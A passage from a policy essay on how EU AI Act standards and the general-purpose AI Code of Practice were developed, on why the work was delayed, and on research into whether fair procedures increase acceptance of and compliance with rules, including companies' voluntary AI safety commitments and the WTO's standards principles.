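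The committee also started before the law was final. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, more than a year after the request and nine months before the deadline. The European Commission had planned a revision of the request in its 2024 work programme for standards, but did not issue it until June 2025. The revision moved the deadline to August 2025. Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* had reported in April that CEN-CENELEC expected the work to run into 2026, so the new deadline was already unrealistic when the Commission set it.

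People close to the work give several other reasons for the delay. Smith writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that JTC 21 is the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the standards community has seen, and that its experts had heated debates about working methods, participation rules and governance. In a separate article, Smith adds that the Commission wanted standards on subjects that had no established practice. The committee's secretariat told EU governments, in slides circulated by the Council of the EU, that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. These accounts are compatible, since a committee can have hundreds of members and still lack people who can turn a legal requirement into a test.

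More money might have helped. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes StandICT.eu, a programme that has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts on digital standards. That averages roughly €8,000 each, which might cover an expert's travel but not many months of drafting.

Other fields have had similar delays. Smith notes that revising the European cement standard has taken more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment.

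### The October 2025 measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC first tried to clear the committee's desk. On 30 September 2025 they postponed any new AI project that the Commission had not requested. Two weeks later they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package, intended to make the standards available by the end of 2026. It works as follows:

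1. A small group of experts who are already active finishes six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The group sends each draft to the responsible working group "for information and final comments".
3. The draft goes to public enquiry as usual, where anyone can comment and national standards bodies vote.
4. If the vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard without a formal vote.
5. Comments from the enquiry wait for the next version, which JTC 21 starts preparing immediately after publication.

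Normally, a working group writes the draft and must agree on it before anyone else votes. Under the package, its members comment on a text that a few colleagues have finished. The last step is a bigger change, because a committee can now publish the standard before it considers the comments from the enquiry. Previously, it could skip the formal vote only if it had considered those comments and accepted no technical changes.

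The leaders of several AI standards projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the consensus-building process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that the new approach broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. The project leaders stood to lose control of their own drafts, but they also wanted the drafts finished and knew the rules well.

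CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the departure was "exceptional", as MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports. They said that they had consulted the EU-funded Annex III organisations, that working groups would still see each draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

The point about the enquiry is only partly convincing. National standards bodies keep their full power because they can still vote no. A trade union that finds a mistake in the draft can submit a comment, but it cannot change the text unless enough national bodies reject the draft. The package therefore takes influence away from those who can only comment, including most of civil society.

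Direct publication may not stay exceptional either. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes it the default for European standards in general after a positive enquiry, and cuts the formal vote to four weeks. This version is milder because a formal vote is still required if the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry, so commenters can still improve the text before publication.

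### Whether comments can wait

Publishing a flawed standard now and correcting it later can be the right choice, depending on how soon the correction comes. Suppose 100,000 qualified people apply for jobs through CV-sorting software each year, and without a standard the software wrongly rejects 10% of them. A draft standard would cut this to 8%. During the enquiry, a trade union points out that the reference set contains too few older applicants. Fixing this would cut the rate to 5% but take another year. The table shows the number of wrong rejections over three years.

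| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year and publish the corrected draft | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Publish now, correct after one year | 8,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| Publish now, correct after two years | 8,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 21,000 |

Publishing now harms 2,000 fewer people than waiting if the correction takes one year, but 1,000 more if it takes two. CEN and CENELEC promised to start on the next version immediately but set no date for finishing it. The committee has already missed two deadlines and may well miss a third, and developers who have built their tests around the first version will have a reason to resist changing it.

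### The first finished standard

EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry. The package allows direct publication only after a positive vote, and the draft failed the vote that closed in January 2026. JTC 21 therefore had to deal with the 1,288 comments, and the ordinary rules then required a formal vote on the revised text.

EN 18286 very probably went to a final vote, although CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the finished standard does not mention one. The working group was due to discuss the comments in March, and Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July, which left enough time for a vote. If the January result had been positive, CEN and CENELEC could have published the draft at once and left all 1,288 comments for the next version.

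The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal in October. At least one group outside industry, the consumer organisation ANEC, was satisfied with its part in the work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements on consumer protection.

About 29 months passed between the Commission's request and the working group's agreement on a draft. The enquiry, revision and final approval took another nine months, and citation took three. The 29 months include any time before the committee started on this text, so they overstate how long drafting took. Still, a process with no votes at all would have produced this standard only nine months sooner. The small drafting groups address the longer delay, before the working group agrees on a draft. Skipping the formal vote saves a few weeks of voting,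 plus the time the committee would have spent answering comments.

### The drafts that remain

European Parliament Research still listed the other standards as unfinished on 21 October 2026, and they looked likely to miss the end-of-year target too. The table compares their status in ETUC's December 2025 newsletter with their status in later reports, including Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority.

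| Subject | December 2025 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Working group finishing its review of more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions | Draft with the Commission by February, still in development in July |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | One draft, due to enter enquiry in January | Three separate drafts by July, all in development |
| Accuracy and robustness | Due to enter enquiry in February | Unfinished in October |
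| Cybersecurity | Under comprehensive redrafting after the Commission found problems | Still in development in July |
| Datasets and bias | First working drafts expected around the new year | Still in development in July |

JTC 21 is also writing a guide to help companies prepare while the standards are late, but it was still unfinished in July.

The order in which the drafts progressed fits the view that committees find value judgements harder than procedures. The quality management standard, which mainly concerns how a company organises its work, came first. The drafts on datasets and bias, which come closest to deciding who may suffer which errors, were furthest behind. This evidence is weak, however, because the cybersecurity draft was also late, although it raises fewer questions of value. A shortage of volunteers may also explain part of the pattern, since ETUC said in its newsletter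 that the dataset project needed more contributions.

### How legislators responded

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with fixed dates as the latest possible start. The amendments would have given JTC 21 some control over when those rules began to apply. A developer that disliked the rules could have delayed them, up to the fixed dates, by prolonging an argument in a working group.

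The final text, which ministers adopted in June 2026 according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), sets only fixed dates. The rules apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, 16 months later than originally planned, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, a year later than planned. These dates hold whether or not the standards are ready, so stalling the standards no longer delays the law. Stalling could still help a developer that wanted to avoid a strict standard or hoped legislators would postpone the rules again.

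The European Parliament and Council of the European Union cited the late appointment of national authorities as well as the late standards. The recitals, published in EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, also call on the Commission to have the necessary support in place "in due time", but they specify no consequence if it fails to do so.

### How experts wrote the Code of Practice

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models), technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. According to the Commission, more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, small firms, academics, copyright holders and civil society organisations.

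The first plenary meeting took place on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and participants had two to four weeks to comment on each. The chairs discussed the comments in meetings and decided what to change. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act and three weeks before developers' duties began.

This process was in some ways more open than standards work. Anyone could read three successive drafts and see when a commitment appeared or disappeared, whereas the public usually sees only one draft of a European standard. But the chairs published nothing between March and July, while they settled the final wording. Two weeks is also a short time for a small organisation to study a long technical text; a public enquiry lasts 12 weeks.

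Two civil society groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, objected in April 2025 that developers of general-purpose models had separate workshops with the chairs. Consulting developers closely made sense because they would have to carry out the commitments, but other participants could not answer arguments they had not heard. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the drafts did too little to protect reliable information. A coalition of authors', performers' and publishers' organisations said the final text failed to address its main concerns about copyright.

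Industry complained that the rules went too far. A week before the Code's publication, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main obligations for two years. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. One side may have had much better grounds than the other, so objections from both are not evidence that the chairs found a fair balance.

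### Who signed

The Commission's list of 1 August 2025 named more than two dozen companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright part an overreach.

Signing was voluntary, but the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It told other developers that they would have to show compliance in other ways and might receive more requests for information. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Its signature shows that it preferred signing to not signing, but doesn't show that it thought the rules were right.

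xAI's choice separates the duties more clearly than a yes or no would. The chapter it accepted overlaps with what leading developers already do under their own safety frameworks. The copyright chapter mainly protects people outside the company, and xAI rejected it.

### Whether consultation without a vote is consensus

Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition, reached through a process for reconciling views. It does not require a vote, so the lack of one does not settle whether the Code rests on consensus.

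The Code's drafters can reasonably claim to have met the condition about process, since they published drafts, collected comments and revised the text several times. It is harder to argue that they met the condition about agreement, because Meta and copyright holders still opposed central parts of the text when the chairs finished it. Meta is one of the largest developers of general-purpose models, and copyright holders are plainly an important interest.

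Sustained opposition would not necessarily have stopped a standards committee either, because its leaders can record the opposition and proceed. But the draft would then have had to pass a ballot of national bodies, where the opponents could have looked for allies. The Code had no such ballot, and its participants never voted. The chairs decided whether they had answered an objection, and the Commission and a board of national representatives then judged whether the Code was adequate.

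The signatures do not fix this, because each company signs only for itself after the text is final, and copyright holders had nothing to sign, although the Code affects them. The Code is best described as expert drafting with broad consultation, followed by individual consent from most of the companies it covers. That can still be a legitimate way to write a voluntary text, but it would be a weaker basis for one that bound everybody.

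The October 2025 package moves JTC 21 towards the same model, in which a few people finish the text and many comment. The main remaining difference is that national bodies can reject the result, as they did with the first draft of EN 18286.

### Speed, blocking power and legal effect

| | JTC 21 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 38 months from request to adoption of the first standard; the others unfinished | A little over nine months from first meeting to publication |
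| Who can block the text | National bodies by voting; the Commission by refusing citation | The Commission and national representatives, by finding it inadequate |
| What a dissenting company can do | Oppose the draft, or use another method and justify it | Refuse to sign, and show compliance another way |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity after citation | Developers may rely on it to show compliance, without a presumption of conformity |

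The two processes differed in too many ways besides voting for the comparison to show that voting makes rules slow. The experts who wrote the Code started with a finished law, while JTC 21 started with a draft. JTC 21 also has to cover ten subjects for everything from exam scoring to medical devices, whereas the Code covers a few dozen companies that make broadly similar products.

The authors of the Code also left the hardest decision to others. The safety chapter requires each signatory to define how much systemic risk it will accept and to justify its choice, but does not say how much is too much. A committee could have finished a standard on CV-sorting software much sooner if it had only needed to tell developers to choose a limit and explain it. (It may yet do so.)

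The difference in legal effect also matters. Legislators removed the Commission's power to approve codes by a binding act on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect". A text with little legal force needs fewer safeguards and gives opponents less reason to fight over every clause. If the EU gave codes a presumption of conformity to benefit from their speed, participants would probably demand votes and appeals, and much of the speed would disappear.

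### Delay as a decision

Critics of slow consensus reply that waiting for agreement favors people who prefer the existing situation, because it continues in the meantime. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks welcomed the delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so people who apply for loans will wait longer for the Act's protection.

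Delay can do great harm even if nobody intends it. Suppose the Act's rules would have cut wrongful rejections from 10% to 5% among 100,000 qualified applicants a year. A 16-month delay would then lead to about 6,700 more wrongful rejections. Nobody knows whether the rules would work that well, and laws against discrimination apply in any case. But a committee that refuses to choose between 5% and 8% because its members disagree is in effect accepting whatever rate developers have now.

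Some effects of the delay will last beyond December 2027. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before that date, it can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A developer that launches CV-sorting software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years. The postponement gives developers 16 more months to launch such products.

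Delaying a standard may be the right decision, because a standard with a bad test can do more harm than no standard. Developers who pass the test are protected by a presumption of conformity. If the reference set contains too few older applicants, an authority that suspects discrimination has to disprove conformity, whereas without the standard the developer would have had to prove it. The Commission's objections to the cybersecurity draft delayed that standard, but they may also have prevented this kind of mistake.

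The argument does show that somebody should take responsibility for the delay. Legislators did so when they adopted the Omnibus, since they chose new dates in public and gave reasons. A working group that lets a dispute continue for another six months makes a similar choice on a smaller scale, but applicants cannot find out who wanted it to continue.

### A provisional rule with an expiry date

As a compromise, a public authority could set a provisional rule while the committee keeps working. Applicants would get some protection immediately, and developers would know the rule was temporary. Whether this helps the committee agree depends on what happens when the rule expires.

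Suppose the authority sets a provisional 18-month limit of 6% on wrongful rejections. In the committee, developers want 8% and a trade union wants 5%, and they would probably settle on 7%.

- If the limit simply lapses, developers can get no limit at all by holding out for 18 months.
- If the limit stays until the committee agrees, the union prefers 6% to the likely compromise, so it has a reason to hold out instead.
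- If the authority has to choose a new limit at the end of the 18 months, using the evidence available by then, neither side can be sure of gaining by holding out.

The third design is the most promising, but it requires an authority that can choose competently and will do so on time. EU legislators have not always acted on time. In 2021 they adopted a temporary law that let online services scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. It was due to expire in August 2024, but they had not agreed on permanent rules, so they extended it to April 2026.

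EU law already contains provisional rules that end when a specified event occurs, rather than on a set date. Common specifications, for example, last only until the Commission cites a matching harmonised standard. Similarly, developers of general-purpose models may rely on the Code of Practice only until a harmonised standard is published. But the Commission has never requested that standard, so the Code could remain in use indefinitely. With a fixed review date, somebody would at least have to decide whether to keep it.

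Provisional rules suit record-keeping and reporting requirements better than limits on error rates. Developers can start keeping logs or reporting error rates for each age group at modest cost, and they lose little if the final standard differs. The reports would also give the committee real figures to discuss. A provisional limit on the error rate is riskier, because a developer might retrain its software to meet 6% and then have to retrain it again to meet 4%. Still, an authority could reasonably impose a limit if wrongful rejections were common and the committee was far from agreement.

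For CV-sorting software, the Commission could combine the two by requiring reports starting in December 2027 and committing to choose a limit itself a year later if JTC 21 had not. Developers would need to know what to measure well before reporting began, so the Commission would have to publish the reporting rules during 2027.

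## Whether a fair procedure changes acceptance and compliance

A limit on wrongful rejections, provisional or permanent, protects job applicants only if developers keep to it. ISO and IEC consider consensus necessary for companies to use a standard widely, and supporters of citizens' assemblies hope people will accept limits that ordinary citizens chose. Both expect people to follow a rule more readily when they think the rule-maker acted fairly. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a legitimate rule-maker gives people a reason to comply. Psychologists and political scientists have often tested whether people act on that reason, though rarely in the case of AI.

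### Tyler's account of procedural justice

The best-known evidence comes from *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990), by the American psychologist Tom Tyler. In 1984, researchers telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago and asked about the police, the courts and how far they themselves obeyed the law. The researchers interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to comply, and people who thought the authorities' procedures were fair were more likely to consider them legitimate. Respondents seemed to care less about winning than about whether officials were neutral and honest, listened to them and treated them with respect.

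Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, explain why fair procedure might matter to a regulator. Threats of punishment work only while somebody is watching, and they can weaken people's own commitment to a rule. People who feel obliged to obey need less watching. If this is right, fair procedure should help most where enforcement is weakest. An inspector can easily check whether a developer of CV-sorting software filed a report on the software's error rate, but would find it much harder to tell whether an engineer stopped looking for errors once the rate fell below 5%.

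The Chicago survey cannot show that fairness causes compliance, because law-abiding people may think better of the police. *The limits of procedural justice*, a critique of this research, accepts that perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy are correlated but finds little evidence that efforts to make policing fairer increase cooperation much.

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested a 40-hour course in fair treatment on 120 high-crime streets in three American cities. They randomly assigned half of the streets to officers who had taken the course. Observers who did not know which officers had been trained found that the trained ones listened more and showed less disrespect. During the nine-month trial, recorded crime was 14% lower on the trained officers' streets than on the comparison streets, after allowing for earlier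 crime levels. Residents of the trained officers' streets were also less likely to say that the police harassed people.

But residents' belief in the legitimacy of the police did not detectably change. In Tyler's theory, fair treatment reduces crime by increasing legitimacy, so the trial supports his prediction that crime will fall but not his explanation for it. Other officers still did roughly half the policing on some of these streets, which may have hidden an effect on legitimacy. The crime result is also uncertain, since residents' calls to report crime did not fall significantly.

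*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a review of 28 studies of police training. Fairness training multiplied the odds that people reported compliance and cooperation by 1.62. If half of them would have cooperated anyway, the training would raise that share to 62%. The estimated effect on legitimacy was almost as large, at 1.58, but too imprecise to rule out chance. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) still doubt that fair treatment by the police reduces crime, but think it worthwhile for its own sake.

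### Fair procedure and unwelcome results

A standards committee makes a single decision that affects thousands of people, whereas police officers deal with people one at a time. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 experiments on decisions that affect a whole group, conducted in Sweden, mostly with high school students. In nine experiments, school classes received an average of about $290, which they could donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers randomly varied how each class made the decision. In the other 18, participants read about a hypothetical decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools.

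Participants stated which result they wanted before learning the decision, then rated the fairness of the procedure and answered the question "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" The researchers then repeated the test with a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults, who read that either a referendum or the local council had decided whether to ban begging.

The table shows some of the comparisons most relevant to standards. Each effect is the change in acceptance on a scale from 0 to 1.

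| Comparison | Participants | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting the preferred result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of expert officials | 312 adults | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Experts decide after a discussion instead of without one | 118 students | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.177 |
| Fair class vote instead of one the experimenter interfered with | 210 students | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Representatives chosen by lottery instead of election | 289 students | −0.014 (not significant) | 0.385 |
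| Referendum instead of the local council | 1,001 adults | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.416 |

In the begging experiment, the referendum raised acceptance by about 0.14 points on the original seven-point scale, and getting the preferred result raised it by about 2.5 points.

The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.123, and a full-scale increase in perceived fairness went with an increase of 0.467 in acceptance. That implies a gain in acceptance of about 0.057 (0.123 × 0.467), but a small negative effect by other routes cancelled more than half of it. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.295 directly. It also made the same procedure look fairer by 0.258, which added about 0.121 (0.258 × 0.467), for a total of 0.416.

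So Tyler could be right that people who perceive a procedure as fair are more likely to accept its outcome, even if changing the procedure has little effect. A developer that wanted an 8% limit and got 5% would probably think less of the committee. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the simplifying assumption that perceived fairness causes acceptance and not the reverse.

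The experiment in which researchers interfered with the vote is an exception. Some classes had to vote again because the experimenter preferred the losing side, and the procedure's effect was more than half as large as the result's. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that people punish an obviously rigged procedure more than they reward an improvement to a decent one. If so, evidence that seven national experts answered to one manager could lose JTC 21 more acceptance than another round of consultation would gain.

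Two other studies also found that procedure tends to matter less than people's views on substance. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports that, in two experiments with the general population, people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* found, in an experiment with about 600 people, that moral agreement with the punished act lowered the perceived legitimacy of the police by 1.10 points. Fairer procedure had a smaller but still clear effect, raising perceived legitimacy by 0.62 points.

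Fair procedure can still be useful. Esaiasson and colleagues point out that it may build trust over many decisions, an effect that a single experiment would miss. A developer that loses the argument over the 5% limit may win the next one, and it has more reason to stay in the committee if it expects a fair hearing both times.

### Confidence in international organisations

Procedure had more effect when people were judging an institution than when they were judging a decision that might have gone against them. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most respondents read one favourable sentence about the United Nations or the International Monetary Fund, such as that it held its meetings in public, and then rated their confidence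 in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading a description.

All six kinds of description raised confidence, by between 0.256 and 0.528 points:

| | Procedure | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Transparent decisions: 0.425 | Strengthens democracy within countries: 0.528 |
| Technocratic | Efficient decisions: 0.460 | Solves problems effectively: 0.368 |
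| Fair | Equal say in decisions: 0.256 | Shares benefits equally: 0.383 |

Procedure and performance therefore mattered about equally. Efficient decisions raised confidence more than an equal say did, which is a problem for a slow committee that hopes to win people over by being inclusive. But this difference may be partly due to chance. Results also varied by subject, and none of the descriptions had a significant effect for climate policy.

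The experiment's design probably explains much of the contrast with the Swedish results. "Performance" here meant doing good in general, so no participant had been on the losing side of a dispute over a ban. The control group also read nothing, and any favourable sentence might have raised confidence a little. We should be cautious about applying the results to safety standards, because we cannot infer from confidence in a standards body whether a developer would obey a limit it disliked.

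### Openness and reasons

Publishing more about how a committee works may not win much acceptance either. De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually*, an experiment with 1,099 participants, found that people were more willing to accept a decision if they thought it had been transparent, but how transparent it actually was had no direct effect. People mostly judged the openness of the process from cues, such as what outside sources said about it.

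A committee could gain acceptance by seeming open, or lose it because a campaign group called it secretive, without changing what it published.

Explaining a decision seems to increase acceptance more than letting people watch it being made. In experiments about decisions in schools, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* found that giving careful reasons after a closed meeting significantly increased acceptance. Opening the meeting helped further only if people saw a respectful and rational debate. de Fine Licht's doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?* (2014), reaches a similar conclusion from five experiments, and adds that transparency can reduce legitimacy when a decision involves life and death. An assembly that openly debated how many deaths to risk from an AI disaster might therefore upset people, even if it debated well. That would not justify hiding the decision, since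 they may be right to be upset.

Opening a process to public view can also change it. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) recounts a remark by the former European commissioner Margot Wallström that television cameras in EU ministers' meetings were making participants gain weight, because the ministers had started holding much longer private lunches beforehand.

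These results favour publishing JTC 21's reasons for rejecting comments over broadcasting its meetings. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and co-authors found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. But people who disliked the decision were reluctant to believe that the politicians had listened. A trade union that asked for a 5% limit and lost might well dismiss a careful reply as an excuse, although outsiders could still judge whether the reply was sound.

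### What the public thinks about AI rules

There is little direct evidence on whether people's acceptance of an AI rule depends on who wrote it. The September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll asked whether AI companies had done enough to prevent harm, not who should write the rules. Someone who distrusts the companies might prefer Congress, independent scientists or a citizens' assembly.

Anthropic's 2023 experiment with public participation compared two models, and OpenAI's compared people's answers with a document. Neither tested whether people outside the trial would accept a rule more readily if they learned that the public had helped write it.

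In the Swedish experiments, whether experts or elected representatives made a decision rarely affected acceptance, and choosing representatives by lottery had no significant effect either. A referendum sometimes increased acceptance, but referendums on every error limit are unlikely. Public participation may still improve the limit itself or give job applicants the say they deserve, but given these results, its supporters shouldn't promise that it will make people accept a limit they dislike.

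A useful experiment would vary only who set the rule. Researchers could ask people which limit on wrongful rejections they prefer, then randomly tell them that a standards committee, a regulator, a developer or a citizens' assembly had chosen 5%. If support for that limit among people who had wanted 8% depended on who was said to have chosen it, that would be better evidence than their answers about whom they trust in general.

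### Whether companies keep their promises

Most safety criteria apply to companies, which do not respond to respectful treatment as a person does. Their staff may, but managers also have to consider costs, customers and fines. The voluntary commitments that companies accepted are the natural place to look for evidence, since no law required them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration first secured in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised.

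The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had joined only in July 2024. The commitment to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) had the lowest average, 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got no points on any of its three questions.

These scores measure published evidence, which may differ from what the companies did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to describe how they protect model weights from theft. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so the commitment on weights barely applied to them. The low scores therefore support requiring disclosure more than they support the claim that companies broke half their promises.

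The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and early signatories tended to score higher than later ones. Companies that helped shape the commitments may have taken them more seriously, but these companies are also larger, face more public scrutiny, and had more time to act before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Twenty companies at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework, which is a clear commitment and much easier to check. Even so, eight had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

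In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, partly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. They also found that many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them, so even a high rate of compliance would mean little.

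These studies suggest that getting companies to agree is not enough to make them follow through in a way others can verify. But they do not show that imposed rules would have done better, because they include no similar companies for which the same commitments were binding. Wang and colleagues recommend defining in advance what counts as fulfilling a promise and requiring companies to report on it. The 2026 White House accord adds outside auditors, which the 2023 commitments lacked.

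### Why signing tells us little about procedure

The experiments on individuals at least assign procedures at random, whereas companies choose whether to sign a code, so differences between signatories and other companies may predate it. Suppose ten developers sign and ten refuse, and a year later eight signatories and three of the others run the tests the code requires. If the same eleven developers were already running those tests before anyone signed, signing did not cause the difference.

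Comparing signatories of the EU's Code of Practice with Meta, which refused to sign, would raise this problem and another, because the Commission also promised to make compliance easier for signatories. Comparing xAI's behavior under the safety chapter it accepted and the copyright chapter it rejected would avoid differences between companies. But xAI chose which chapter to accept, and probably chose the one it found easier to comply with.

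Harmonised standards raise the same difficulty. If most providers of high-risk systems adopt EN 18286, they may do so because they respect the committee's work, or because they want the presumption of conformity and the business of customers who ask for the standard. High adoption would suggest that the standard is useful, but it would not show whether providers adopted it because it was developed by consensus.

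Random assignment makes causes easier to identify in laboratory studies, but these studies mostly record what people say about hypothetical decisions or involve only a few hundred dollars. Telling a researcher that you would comply with a standard is much easier than retraining your software to meet it.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

A regulator could separate procedure from enforcement by testing them on many smaller firms. Suppose it wants developers of CV-sorting software to limit wrongful rejections and report their error rates. It could:

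1. Ask every firm which limit it prefers, and measure its current error rate.
2. Invite half the firms, chosen at random, to help write the rule, with real influence over the text.
3. Apply the same finished rule to all of them, and give them all the same explanation of it.
4. Randomly assign half the firms in each group to frequent inspections and the rest to rare ones.
5. Have independent testers send the software identical sets of applications without warning, and count the wrongful rejections.

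Every firm would face the same rule, so a difference in compliance between invited and uninvited firms would come from the invitation. All firms would get the same explanation of the rule because those that helped write it would otherwise understand it better, and might comply more for that reason alone. Asking firms beforehand what limit they prefer would show whether participation also increases compliance among firms that wanted a weaker one. The table gives invented compliance rates.

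| | Rare inspections | Frequent inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Not invited to help write the rule | 50% | 80% |
| Invited | 60% | 82% |

In this example, participation adds ten percentage points when inspections are rare but only two when they are frequent. Frequent inspections add at least 22 points whether or not firms participate. A regulator with few inspectors would have a practical reason to involve firms, but their involvement would not replace inspections.

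The main obstacle is the number of firms required. Researchers would need about 390 in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%. There may be enough employers and software suppliers for that, but there are far too few frontier model developers.

To study frontier developers, researchers would have to settle for following the same companies over time. They could record which commitments each company helped to write and check its conduct before and after it agreed to them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests turning each commitment into specific controls that a reviewer can check. "Appropriate oversight", for example, might become a rule that somebody outside the product team must approve the test results before release. If companies followed the controls they had helped write more often than equally costly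 ones written by others, including when no inspection was due, that would be some evidence for the consensus view. With so few companies, however, researchers could still easily mistake one developer's conscientiousness for the effect of a fair procedure.

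## How the legitimacy of a process is assessed in practice

Nobody has measured how much more likely AI developers are to follow a rule made by a fair procedure, but governments still have to decide which standards to rely on, and they use written tests to do so. Some tests cover how a standards body works, while others cover only what it wrote. A body that fails a test can lose its protection against certain lawsuits, or the only consequence may be a paragraph in an annual report.

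### The WTO's six principles

Under World Trade Organization rules, a country that writes a technical regulation must, with some exceptions, base it on any relevant international standard. In 2000 the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade (TBT) adopted six principles for developing such standards. The table summarises them from the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) and gives an invented example of how a standard on CV-sorting software could fail to meet each one.

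| Principle | What the standards body should do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Announce work early, give members drafts on request, and allow time for written comments | A country learns of the 5% limit after the comment period |
| Openness | Admit relevant bodies from at least all WTO members, at every stage from proposal to vote | Some countries may comment but not vote |
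| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile conflicting arguments | The test suits one developer's software |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory needs and new science, avoid distorting competition, and review obsolete standards | The reference set no longer resembles real applications |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting other international bodies | Two bodies define "wrongful rejection" differently |
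| Development dimension | Find tangible ways to help developing countries take part | Poorer countries cannot afford to attend |

These are recommendations, but ignoring them can have legal consequences. Mexico challenged American rules on which tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label, relying on a definition from an international dolphin conservation agreement. According to *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on the ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat that definition as an international standard because the organization that produced it was not open to all WTO members. Mexico therefore could not hold the United States to the definition, though countries could still choose to use it.

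SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, would do much better on openness. It had 51 participating and 26 observing members in November 2025, according to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*. It would do less well on the development dimension, since members from the Global South send small delegations and often abstain. Under the WTO principles, developing countries should not be excluded "de facto", but the tuna ruling depended on formal membership. It is therefore unclear whether a standard would lose its status because poorer countries could join the committee but not afford to contribute.

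The principles also treat countries as the main participants. Wherever possible, one delegation should represent all of a country's standards bodies. The text mentions that all relevant interests should have a place in the process, but a committee could satisfy the openness principle even if every delegation consisted of developers' employees.

### Five attributes in American law

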